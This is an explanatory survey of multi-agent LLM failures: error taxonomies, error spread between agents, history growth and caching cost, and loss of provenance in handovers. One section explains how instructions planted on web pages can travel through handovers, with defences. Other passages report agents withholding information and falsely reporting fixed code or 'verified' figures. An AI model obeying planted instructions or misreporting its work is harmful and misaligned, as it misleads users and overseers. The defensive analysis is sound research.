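Cemri and colleagues built a taxonomy of such failures, called MAST. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems, without a list of failures to look for. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This shows that they could apply the definitions consistently, which is easier for people who have worked on the definitions together than for people new to them.

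The researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to label the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its kappa with the experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of its labels were correct.

| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
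| System design | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| System design | Not recognising that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
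| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Stopping too early | 6.2% |
| Verification | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |

The three groups account for about 44%, 32% and 24% of the total. These shares add up to 100%, so they show how the recorded failures divide between failure modes, not how many runs had each one. A run can have several failures and still succeed.

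The low share for withheld information is weak evidence that planners can usually rely on complete replies. ChatDev, MetaGPT (another simulated software company) and AG2 produced about 83% of the traces, mostly on programming and mathematics. The system with the phone agent, in which one agent often has facts that another needs, supplied only 30 traces. Withholding is also hard to spot, because a reader has to know that the agent had the fact. Cemri and colleagues warn that a missing fact can look the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it or the harness dropped it.

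The most common failures can be very different when agents are arranged differently. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the MAST taxonomy to failed runs in which agents could consult a stronger model. Ignored input accounted for only 1.9% of the failures in MAST, but in these runs it was one of the two dominant errors, along with incorrect verification. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise only when agents have private information and act for different people, conditions that MAST didn't test. MAST's 14 modes are therefore more useful as a checklist than for predicting what will go wrong in a new system.

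### Design or ability

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't remove these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. They accept, however, that failures in the largest group, "system design", can also come from the model. An agent may disobey a specification because its prompt is poor or because the model is bad at following instructions. To separate these explanations, one has to change the design while keeping the same model.

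They did this with ChatDev, using GPT-4o throughout. They rewrote the role prompts so that only a superior agent could end a conversation, which gave the chief executive the final say over the chief product officer. Success on a set of 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, which is only three more working programs, 11 instead of 8. The new prompts also made other changes, such as telling the tester to cover special cases, so giving the chief executive the final say may not have caused this small gain. In a second version, the agents kept revising until the chief technology officer confirmed that they had satisfied every review. This produced 13 working programs.

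A test on 200 mathematics problems, repeated six times, is more convincing. A clearer prompt with a verification step significantly raised GPT-4o's accuracy, from 84.25% to 89.00%. Part of the gain may come from a new line that told the agents what to answer when a problem lacked data. Splitting the work between a problem solver, a coder and a verifier also helped GPT-4o, but did not significantly improve GPT-4's accuracy.

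The study's results with open models show more clearly how design and ability interact. This table gives the number of runs with each failure, out of 100 for each combination:

| Failure | Qwen2.5 32B, ChatDev | Qwen2.5 32B, MetaGPT | CodeLlama 7B, ChatDev | CodeLlama 7B, MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating completed steps | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Not recognising completion | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
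| Drifting away from the task | 9 | 0 | 76 | 57 |
| Disobeying the role | 4 | 1 | 45 | 12 |
| Checking incompletely or not at all | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |

With Qwen, switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT almost eliminated the failure to recognise completion, so when a model seems unable to stop, the system may be the cause. The same switch helped CodeLlama much less. Within ChatDev, replacing CodeLlama with Qwen cut drifting from 76 runs to 9 but left repetition unchanged. Design therefore causes many of these failures, but a weak model limits how much a better design can help. MetaGPT also made one failure more common, as Qwen skipped or skimped on verification three times as often there as in ChatDev.

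### What newer models have changed

MAST's best-known figures, failure rates of 41% to 86.7%, come from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on benchmarks of differing difficulty, and are now out of date. Some later papers misreport them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), for example, describes them as failure rates in production, which Cemri and colleagues never measured. None of the newer studies discussed here repeats the original tests with current models, so they don't provide an updated range, but they do measure what happens when more capable models have to work together.

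Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle that a single agent could usually solve. They then split each puzzle between two copies of the same model, so that neither copy had enough information alone. The tax is the drop in the average score:

$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}}.$$

When two agents each held half of a puzzle, the weakest models scored roughly half as high as they did alone. The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, but even the strongest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored lower than they did alone. In failed conversations, agents typically stated facts that were in neither half, didn't ask for the information they lacked, didn't combine the two halves, or accepted an answer without working it out again.

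Adding a prompt instruction to counter each of these habits recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. The most useful instruction depended on the puzzle. For path-finding puzzles, it was the instruction to work the answer out again, and without it the other three recovered almost nothing. For scheduling and similar constraint puzzles, it was the instruction to ask questions.

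The gap is larger on real programming tasks. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same program. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Agents left direct questions unanswered, sent messages too late to be useful and broke promises about which code they would change. Letting them exchange messages reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't raise the success rate. These agents were equals with no planner over them, so the result shows how badly capable models can communicate but doesn't measure how often a team led by a planner fails.

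A capable agent may still fail to share information that other agents need. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a game where each agent needed information held by others. Agents lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told all of them to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the software answered every request automatically, o3 reached 95%, so the agents could request information and complete tasks well enough, and their failure to send information to each other had held the group back.

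Yadav and colleagues conclude that some capable models withhold information, but the evidence is less clear for o3-mini. It answered 95% of requests in ordinary play, but its score fell to 17% when the software issued the requests for it. The large number of automatic requests may itself have caused problems. Either way, a developer can't infer from a model's general test scores that it will share information readily as an assistant.

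Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to isolate the effect of how agents are arranged by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools and prompt template in five arrangements. Each arrangement forecast the outcomes of 100 prediction markets without web access. No two arrangements differed significantly after correcting for multiple comparisons. But a sample of 100 could easily miss a moderate effect, and agents forecasting from the same information have little to withhold from each other. The experiment still avoids a flaw in many comparisons, including the one between ChatDev and MetaGPT, where the agents may differ in what they read as well as in how they cooperate.

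### How one wrong result spreads

In the Eastmere run, the agent that does the division gives a wrong answer without making a mistake of its own. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) separates two sources of error: an agent can go wrong by itself or inherit an error through a message. In a simple chain, if each agent errs by itself with probability $q$ and takes over its predecessor's error with probability $\alpha$, independently of each other, then the chance that agent $k$ gives a wrong result is

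$$p_k = 1 - (1-q)(1-\alpha p_{k-1}).$$

Suppose $q$ is 5%. If agents adopt 80% of the errors they receive, the third agent is wrong 11.7% of the time, and the error rate approaches 21% in a very long chain. If they adopt only 20%, the error rate stays near 6% however long the chain is. How critically each agent reads its messages can therefore matter more than the number of agents.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested the resilience of agent teams by making one agent deliberately faulty. They either rewrote its prompt to make it produce inconspicuous mistakes, or intercepted its messages and had a model corrupt a fifth of the lines. The other agents were not told. The researchers tested six systems, including CAMEL, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on programming, mathematics, translation and judging text.

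| Arrangement | Systems | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7 points |
| Flat: agents exchange messages as equals | CAMEL, SPP | 10.5 points |
| Hierarchical: a higher agent reviews others that also talk to each other | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5 points |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to a higher agent that receives several answers to the same question, so it can compare a faulty answer with a sound one. An orchestrator that sends one worker to find Eastmere's population gets only one answer and lacks this advantage, so the result isn't a clear case for putting an orchestrator in charge. The exact drops are uncertain, since the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical systems under the two methods, but the order of the three arrangements was the same with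 both models and both methods.

Errors reduced performance most in programming, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 in translation. Obvious errors were often harmless, because another agent noticed them and asked for a correction. In one CAMEL conversation, the planner spotted a mistake that the researchers had inserted, and the assistant, in correcting it, also fixed an earlier mistake of its own. Agents missed subtler errors more often. When a faulty agent left a bug in the code and claimed in a comment to have fixed it, its partner approved the code.

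A faulty planner reduced performance somewhat more than a faulty assistant did. CAMEL solved 25.3% of 164 programming problems with a faulty planner and 29.3% with a faulty assistant. MetaGPT showed a similar gap between its product manager and its engineer. The differences amount to only seven or eight problems, but they are consistent with the agents' instructions, which let the planner demand corrections and expect the assistant to do what the planner asks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Barrak's related finding that, in a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

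Errors that arise naturally can also take many steps to show up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found that the first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the error's origin. The gap was 8.5 steps for misread observations, such as taking the district for the town, and five for invented facts, although only ten runs had misread observations. In 90% of the Magentic-One runs, the trace contained evidence against the error that no agent used, so the agents needed a reason to recheck what they had already found more than they needed another search.

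In *MASIF* (2026), only 17.6% of the step-level errors in multi-agent runs carried over into later work unrepaired. An orchestrator redirected the run after 9.8% of errors, and another agent compensated for just 1.4%. In most of the remaining cases, the agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from debates, in which several agents answer the same question and then discuss it. Of the 3,211 debates it classified, all of which ended in a wrong answer, 94.9% involved a failure to recover from an error and 83.4% involved a problem in how the agents reached agreement. The 94.9% figure is less striking than it sounds, because almost any debate that ends in a wrong answer could count as a failed recovery.

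Of the 500 successful debates used for comparison, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning mistakes were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%, but the agents held on to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failures and only 8% of the successes. Many failures appeared in the second round, just after the agents had read each other's answers. A planner and an assistant don't normally answer the same question side by side, so these rates may not apply to them. But settling on a wrong assumption early is still a danger, since the planner builds every later instruction on it.

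### Verifiers, structured messages and a final say

A separate verifier is the most direct way to stop an error from spreading. Huang and colleagues added an "Inspector" that read and corrected every message, and they also let the ordinary agents challenge the messages they received. In Self-collaboration, a team of three programming agents, a faulty coder had reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 43.3%. The two measures together raised it to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. Letting agents challenge messages raised it to 70.7% by itself, and this needs no extra agent. The tests used short programming problems with errors that the researchers had planted, so a verifier may do less well on a long web search.

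Many verifiers check the wrong thing. ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that compiled but didn't follow the rules of chess. Bad checking remains common with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found incorrect verification in 66% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 14% of successful ones. Step repetition, the most common failure in MAST, appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones, so it hardly distinguished them. A developer who can fix only one of these problems should probably choose verification.

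A verifier also needs something to check against, and a bare "120,000" doesn't provide it. Pitre and colleagues found that giving agents a retrieval tool cut failures on questions requiring several documents from 74.6% to 36.4%, while going from three agents to seven brought no significant improvement. This suggests using extra computation to reopen the source before adding another agent to discuss the answer.

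Structured messages can make that check easier. The planner could require the assistant to return a number, the place it describes, the year and the page instead of a sentence. *Maat* (2026) describes a program that checks each handover for missing fields and for names that change between messages. If the planner had asked for "Eastmere (town)" and the reply gave "Eastmere District", such a program could stop the run without calling a model. It can't detect a wrong number in a reply that has every field filled in.

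A fixed format doesn't make an agent report what matters, either. HyperAgent's planner used messages with separate fields for context and request, and still mistook an example for a real test result. In *Lost in Delegation*, telling executors to report failed retrievals brought only limited gains. Strict formats can even cause failures with weaker models. *MASLab* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that when AgentVerse ran on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, format errors caused 53% of its failures on one set of general-knowledge questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. Current models follow formats much better, but a developer using a small, cheap assistant should still test whether it can follow the format.

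Giving one agent the final say mainly helps a group decide when to stop. It prevents a subordinate from ending the work too soon, as in ChatDev, and makes one agent responsible for ending an argument, but it doesn't make the decision correct. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, a hierarchy made the group switch back and forth between answers less often but didn't reduce failures overall, and assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. The orchestrator that rejected the right date for *A Gathering of Shadows* also had the final say. An agent with that authority should have to open the source before it overrules the agent that read it.

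## What enters the history and how it grows

Almost everything an agent reads or writes goes into its history and normally stays there for the rest of the run. This includes the text of a source the agent reopens to check a figure.

Tool results usually take up the most room in the history. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in real runs with models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tool results were the largest part of the history and kept growing. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed one long session of a production agent. Standing instructions and tool descriptions made up almost all of the agent's first input, but by the end, earlier actions and results made up 84.3% of the input. At step 261, the model read 166,721 tokens to write 151.

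### Who wrote the text

A history mixes the work of many authors, and some of them deserve much more trust than others.

| Text in the history | Who wrote it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The user, the developer or the planner | They settle what the agent should do, but any facts in them may be wrong |
| Replies from an assistant | A language model | They need checking against a source, since the model may have misread or invented something |
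| Text of a web page | Anyone able to publish or edit the page | It shows what the page contained, and has no authority to give instructions |
| Extracts from documents | The document's author, with a program or model choosing the passage | The wording is reliable if a program copied it, but a heading, unit or date may be missing |
| Tool errors | The tool's developer or a remote site | They show that a call failed, but may give the wrong reason |
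| Output of code | A program, often one that a model wrote | It is exact for the given code and inputs, either of which may be wrong |
| Summaries | A language model | They are a useful guide, but a reader can't see what the model left out |
| Abandoned plans | The planner, earlier in the run | They show what the planner once intended and no longer apply |

The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. An abandoned plan looks much like the current one unless the harness removes it. Magentic-One does this by clearing the agents' contexts when it replans. Tool results are hard to shorten safely because they mix prose with exact values such as file paths and identifiers. *In-Model Context Compression* found that the prose can be heavily compressed, but one wrong character in an exact value can make a later action fail. In the Eastmere example, a summary of the water company's website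 could leave out whole paragraphs but would have to keep the link to the annual report intact.

### The arithmetic of rereading

Because the model keeps nothing between calls, an ordinary harness sends it the whole history every time. Suppose that each of the twelve Eastmere steps adds 6,500 tokens, and that the model reads the history after every step. It reads 6,500 tokens after the first step, 13,000 after the second and 78,000 after the twelfth. Over the whole run it reads

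$$6{,}500 \times (1 + 2 + \cdots + 12) = 6{,}500 \times \frac{12 \times 13}{2} = 507{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

For $n$ steps that each add $h$ tokens, the total is

$$T(n) = h\sum_{k=1}^{n} k = \frac{h}{2}\,(n^2 + n).$$

The history grows in proportion to $n$, but the total reading grows roughly with $n^2$. With 24 steps instead of 12, the final history would double to 156,000 tokens, and the total reading would rise to 1,950,000 tokens, almost four times as much.

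Every request also repeats a fixed opening, such as the standing instructions and the tool descriptions. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) includes this opening, of length $F$, in a formula for $R$ calls, the first of which reads nothing else:

$$X = RF + \frac{R(R-1)}{2}\,h.$$

If the opening has 10,000 tokens and the Eastmere agent makes 13 calls, one before the first step and one after each step, it reads 637,000 tokens in total. Of these, 130,000 come from the opening and 507,000 from what the steps add to the history. At this length, 1% more calls means about 1.9% more reading, and the figure approaches 2% as runs get longer.

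*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the same pattern in real runs, in which agents explore Google Street View images to work out where they are or to find objects. On the object-finding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's median input rose from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the fortieth. The median total for a run was 649,000 input tokens, about twenty times the median input at the fortieth step. Across all the models in the main test, 93 runs ended because a request was too large for the provider to accept.

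The total grows quadratically only when the harness sends the full history each time. *Green SARC* (2026) found a gentler rise in 8,902 real chatbot conversations, and treats quadratic growth as a failure of naive orchestration that conversations can avoid. People may also write shorter messages later in a long chat, which would slow the rise even if the software sent the full history.

### What caching changes

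A model calculates intermediate values for each token in a prompt and uses them to process later tokens. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, a cache stores these values for the opening part of a prompt. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the model can reuse them and has to process only the new text in full.

Caching cuts the input cost of the Eastmere run from $4.06 to about $0.87. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens without caching, $10 per million written to the cache and $0.20 per million read from it. Instead of paying the $8 rate on all 507,000 tokens, the agent writes 78,000 to the cache once and reads the other 429,000 from it. The cost of rereading still grows quadratically with the number of steps, but it would take about 100 steps to match the cost of writing.

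Caching also shortens the wait before the model starts to answer, by up to about 80% according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*. However, a long cached history still slows the model down, because it has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. Chang and colleagues estimate that this work grows roughly with $U(C+U)$, where $C$ is the number of cached tokens and $U$ is the number of new ones. By this estimate, the text added by the twelfth Eastmere step takes twelve times as much work to process as the first step's text, although both add 6,500 tokens.

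Caching doesn't shorten the history. The model still has 78,000 tokens in its context window at the end, and cached text can mislead it just as easily as new text.

The savings also depend on how long the planner waits between requests. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it, while OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes on its recent models. If an assistant spends six minutes on the water company's report, a planner running on Claude with the default setting has to write its history to the cache again, at extra cost. Chang and colleagues studied 35,037 sessions of a coding agent whose cache also lasted five minutes. At least one entry expired in 59.4% of the sessions, and they estimate that rebuilding expired entries accounted for 31.5% of the total cost.

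Removing an abandoned plan from the middle of the history also makes the model process everything after it again, because the cache matches a prompt only up to the first changed token. For a short run, it may take less computation to leave the old plan in place and mark it clearly as abandoned.

### Who sees what

Separate histories reduce the amount of reading. If two assistants did six Eastmere steps each, they would read 273,000 tokens between them instead of 507,000, plus whatever they needed to exchange. But neither would see the other's pages, and the planner would see only what the system's rules allowed. The table shows the effect after step 3, when the assistant has noted the population from the page about Eastmere District.

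| Rule | What reaches the planner | What the planner cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the full conversation | The page and the reply "120,000" | Any claim that has no tool result behind it |
| The assistant passes on only its reading | "120,000" | Whether the page describes the town, and how old the figure is |
| A public conversation, with raw results in a separate notebook | "120,000" | The same things, though another agent can check them later |
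| Agents exchange files that the planner doesn't open | A note that the step is complete | Anything about the result itself |

CAMEL shares every message between its two agents. If the conversation also contained the raw tool results, a planner could notice the word "District" itself. This arrangement would be the best for checking, but it would also use the most tokens because both agents would reread the same growing history.

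*AgentX* (Tokal, Jha and colleagues, 2025) works in the second way. One agent divides the task into stages, a planner writes detailed steps for each stage and an executor carries them out. At the end of a stage, the executor summarises only the information it considers relevant, and the next stage's executor receives that summary. This keeps bulky search results out of later stages, but the executor has to judge what will matter before any agent has reached the later steps. If it leaves out the word "District", no later agent can recover it without visiting the page again.

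The summary can be more or less detailed. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), the orchestrator gets a record containing the tool's name, the subgoal and a brief result for each completed action. In the Eastmere run, the record might give the population as 120,000, but the orchestrator wouldn't see the page the number came from.

Mao and colleagues let their planner keep some of the evidence. A separate model, the Compressor, writes a short account of the exploration so far, and the planner reads it along with selected images from the run. The planner used 57% to 61% fewer tokens than it did without the Compressor, though this count excludes the other models' tokens. Accuracy stayed at 24.39% on finding objects and fell from 30.00% to 26.25% on naming places, a difference of about three questions.

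Ou, Vaduguru and Fried (2025), in *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning*, tested the notebook arrangement on travel planning. They built their system with Microsoft's AutoGen framework and describe its full state as $w = (c, N, G)$, where $c$ is the public conversation, $N$ the notebook and $G$ the user's goal. Five rules determine who sees what:

1. Every agent sees the goal and the public conversation.
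2. Each expert, such as the hotel agent, sees the results of its own tool calls, which stay out of the public conversation.
3. The software copies those results into the notebook.
4. The agents that put together the final itinerary read the notebook.
5. The orchestrator chooses the next agent from the goal and the conversation alone. It never reads the notebook and never writes in the conversation.

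The notebook gives the final agents exact names and flight numbers that the experts may have left out or garbled in conversation. Without it, 17.5% of the itineraries contained at least one place or other item that didn't exist in the test's database. With GPT-4o and a fixed order of speakers, adding the notebook raised the share of user requirements that the plans met from 12.90% to 39.78%. The share of plans that met every requirement rose only from 1.25% to 5.00%. The whole-plan percentages are all multiples of 1.25, which suggests about 80 tasks and a gain of only three plans.

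The orchestrator worked fairly well without the raw results. With Claude Sonnet 4, the share of plans with no failures rose from 15% to 25% when the orchestrator replaced the fixed order. It often sent the conversation back to the hotel and transport experts, and failures in those areas fell. The orchestrator can act on a budget conflict because the conflict is visible in the public conversation, but the Eastmere mistake would not be visible there. An agent that wrote the final answer from the notebook could still catch that mistake, but only after the other agents had done all the remaining work.

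The orchestrator in *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and passes files between mathematical research agents without looking at the contents. It keeps a ledger with an identifier, description, owner and status for each task. Passing files unread works for mathematics because other agents review the arguments and a proof-checking program can verify formal proofs. No comparable program can confirm that a web page describes the right Eastmere, so a research system with this design would need an agent assigned to open the sources.

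### How a figure loses its source

The population figure shows how information is lost between agents. Suppose the page is on the district council's website and gives the number as a provisional estimate for mid-2023.

| Stage | Text | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | "Eastmere District had about 120,000 residents in mid-2023 (provisional)", on the council's website | Nothing |
| Extract | "Eastmere District had about 120,000 residents in mid-2023 (provisional)" | The source |
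| Assistant's report | "Eastmere had 120,000 residents in 2023." | "District", "about" and "provisional" |
| Planner's summary | "Population verified: 120,000" | The date |
| Final answer | "Eastmere lost 5,000 litres per resident in 2024." | The population figure itself |

The summary now also includes the word "verified", though no agent checked anything. Each change looks like ordinary editing, and an agent that reads only the latest version has no reason to suspect that the figure covers the wrong area.

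*Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) reports experiments on a system in which models interview a writer, extract the main points and answer readers' questions. Each handover lost or distorted information, and the answers presented facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates a similar problem with a question that requires comparing dates. The next agent receives a fluent answer without the doubts that should have led it to check.

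*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) measured how readily models treat repetition as confirmation. Twelve models read sets of five web pages that repeated a claim about something fictional. All five pages in a set relied on the same weak source, such as an anonymous forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, presented the claim as established in at most 5% of the 100 cases. The other seven did so in 29% to 96%.

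A model's correct judgement can also be lost when another agent takes over. GPT-4o correctly assessed 97 of the 100 weak claims when asked directly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of the 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to 3.

The label worked better than more raw evidence. The model most prone to the error still made it in 22 of 30 cases when given a list of which page cited which, but in none when given the correct verdict. Passing on sources is therefore not always enough. The agent that reads them also needs to pass on its assessment in a form the next agent can't easily lose, such as a separate field. If the assessment is wrong, the field will spread the mistake just as reliably.

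In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tracked claims through a chain of five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. The available evidence neither supported nor contradicted these claims. When the agents were five different small models, only 31% of the final versions still meant the same as the original. Much of this change happened at one stage, where Mistral 7B cut the share from 79% to 42%, so a single weak agent can cause most of the change in meaning.

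When all five agents used the same model, 63% of the claims kept their meaning in plain text, compared with 97% when the agents passed on a structured record of the claim, its source, evidence, status and earlier handovers. Part of the improvement may come from the format, since a model filling in a field can copy the claim, though copying is what a developer wants for a population figure. The instructions also asked every agent for a "verified" summary but gave it no way to verify anything, which may have encouraged some of the changes in the plain-text version.

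### Instructions planted in a page

Losing track of who wrote something is also a security problem. Labels mark which parts of the history came from the user and which came from a tool, and developers train models to treat the two differently. This training doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore a command in a tool result. If someone plants an instruction on a web page, an agent that reads the page may treat the instruction as part of its task.

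Handovers can make such an instruction look more legitimate. An assistant may report it to the planner as something that needs doing, with no sign that it came from a stranger's web page. If the planner includes it in the next instruction, another assistant receives it with the planner's full authority.

One defence is to have the planner write the plan before any agent reads untrusted text, and to let the harness run only the tool calls that the plan allows. The Eastmere plan needs searches, page visits, a download and a calculation. A malicious page could still supply a false population figure, but it couldn't make the agent send an email, because the harness would refuse the call. The harness has to enforce the plan because agents often depart from a plan that is only text in their history.

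A fixed plan protects the choice of actions better than it protects the information those actions use. If the plan tells the agent to email a report to an address on a web page, whoever controls the page controls where the report goes, so the address should come from the user or another trusted source. Replanning can let the page influence the actions too, because a planner that has read the page may copy an instruction planted there into its new plan. A developer who needs replanning can let the planner change the steps while keeping the permitted tools and recipients fixed.

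Some systems already have features that would limit the damage, though their designers added them for other reasons. The planner in AgentX gives the executor only the tools the current stage requires, which is meant to prevent distraction and reduce cost. In MechMath Agent Team, text planted in a file can't directly reach the orchestrator, which never opens the file, and each of the other agents can write only to its own folder.

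### Slack's structured records

Slack uses a team of agents to investigate security alerts. An investigation can take hundreds of model calls and produce megabytes of text. A Director chooses the questions, Experts search the relevant data and a Critic reviews their findings. Engineer Dominic Marks's account from April 2026, Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications*, explains how the company stopped passing message histories from one agent's run to the next. Three records replace them:

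- The Journal contains the Director's notes. Each entry has a type (decision, observation, finding, question, action or hypothesis), along with the time and the stage of the investigation. Every agent reads it.
- The Review contains the Critic's assessment of each finding, with a credibility score from 0 to 1.
- The Timeline combines the credible findings into one sequence of events. It also lists up to three important gaps in the evidence.

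These records keep much of the information that ordinary summaries lose. They label hypotheses differently from confirmed findings, and Experts must cite the tool calls that support their conclusions. The Critic starts from a summary of the findings, but it can open any cited call and read the search terms and the raw result. In the Eastmere example, a Critic could follow the citation to the page and see that it describes the district.

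Judging by the scores, this checking seems necessary. Of 170,000 findings, 37.7% scored at least 0.9, the band for findings supported by several sources. About a quarter scored below 0.5, including 15.4% for which the Expert had misinterpreted the evidence or provided none. These figures are the Critic's judgements, and Slack doesn't compare them with assessments by people. Slack uses a stronger model for the Critic and gives it narrow questions, which should reduce its mistakes but can't rule them out.

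Marks illustrates the system with an alert about a change to an operating system, a false alarm triggered when a developer installed software. The Timeline scored 0.83. Among its gaps, the Critic noted that a second analyst had searched under the wrong field name and missed the relevant process. A long chat log would probably contain this mistake too, but the Director might easily overlook it there.

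The Timeline also drops findings that don't fit the rest of the evidence. Marks sees this as protection against invented findings, which have to fit the evidence better than the real ones to survive, but it could also remove a correct finding. If three Experts all took the figure of 120,000 from the page about Eastmere District and a fourth found the town's own figure of 40,000, the correct number would be the outlier. The Critic might even give 120,000 a higher score for having several sources, the same mistake many models made in LaunderBench. To avoid this, the Critic would need to check whether the sources are independent before counting them.

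## Long histories, falling performance and the remedies

Slack's agents read short records instead of the full history, and Magentic-One clears its agents' contexts when it replans. Both designs guard against the effects of an overly long history. Agents fail more often in long runs, but there are two different explanations for this.

One explanation for falling performance in long runs is context rot, meaning that the model uses its history less well as the text grows. The other is that a long run has more steps that depend on one another, so there are more chances to make a mistake that ruins the rest. The two are hard to separate because text and steps usually grow together. Shortening the history without changing the task should help the agent if length is the problem, but not if the number of steps is. In that case, it may hurt if a later step needed the missing text.

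### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $r$, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing a task of $H$ steps is then

$$P(\text{success}) = r^H.$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes ten steps 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37%, because $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The length of the text isn't a factor in this calculation, so an agent with a perfect memory would show the same decline.

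Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln r}.$$

At a 50% success rate, this is about 69 steps when $r$ is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. An improvement that is barely visible on a short test can therefore make an agent useful for tasks ten times as long.

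Real agents follow the formula only roughly. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports 23,392 runs with ten models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks, so the formula predicts a rate of $0.758^4$, or 33%, on tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2% of them. The average for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, whereas the formula predicts 34%. Some models evidently get worse as a run goes on, while others complete more long tasks than they would if their errors were independent.

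The assumption that agents never repair a mistake also matters a good deal. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long runs fail mainly because the agent can't see its first serious error and so can't recover, and that the frequency of errors matters less. In the Eastmere run, several searches could fail without harm, but mistaking the district's population for the town's would make the answer wrong.

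### Search agents that stop early

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of context rot in web research. The researchers tested GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, with context windows of about 200,000 tokens, or 256,000 for Qwen3.5. The agents worked in a ReAct loop with tools for searching, visiting pages and submitting an answer, and could take up to 100 turns. They answered two sets of web questions, BrowseComp and xbench-DeepSearch, as well as BrowseComp-Plus, which replaces the web with a fixed collection of documents. The researchers ran most experiments five times.

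A judge model sorted each run by how it ended. The agent could give up, answer while its reasoning admitted unresolved doubts, answer confidently, or run out of room or turns. The judge agreed with human annotators on 98.7% of 300 runs. This table gives the percentages for a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions:

| Model | Correct | Confident but wrong | Uncertain and wrong | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
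| GLM-4.7 | 33.8 | 8.0 | 19.6 | 38.6 |
| GLM-5.0 | 44.6 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 35.0 | 11.6 | 33.6 | 19.8 |
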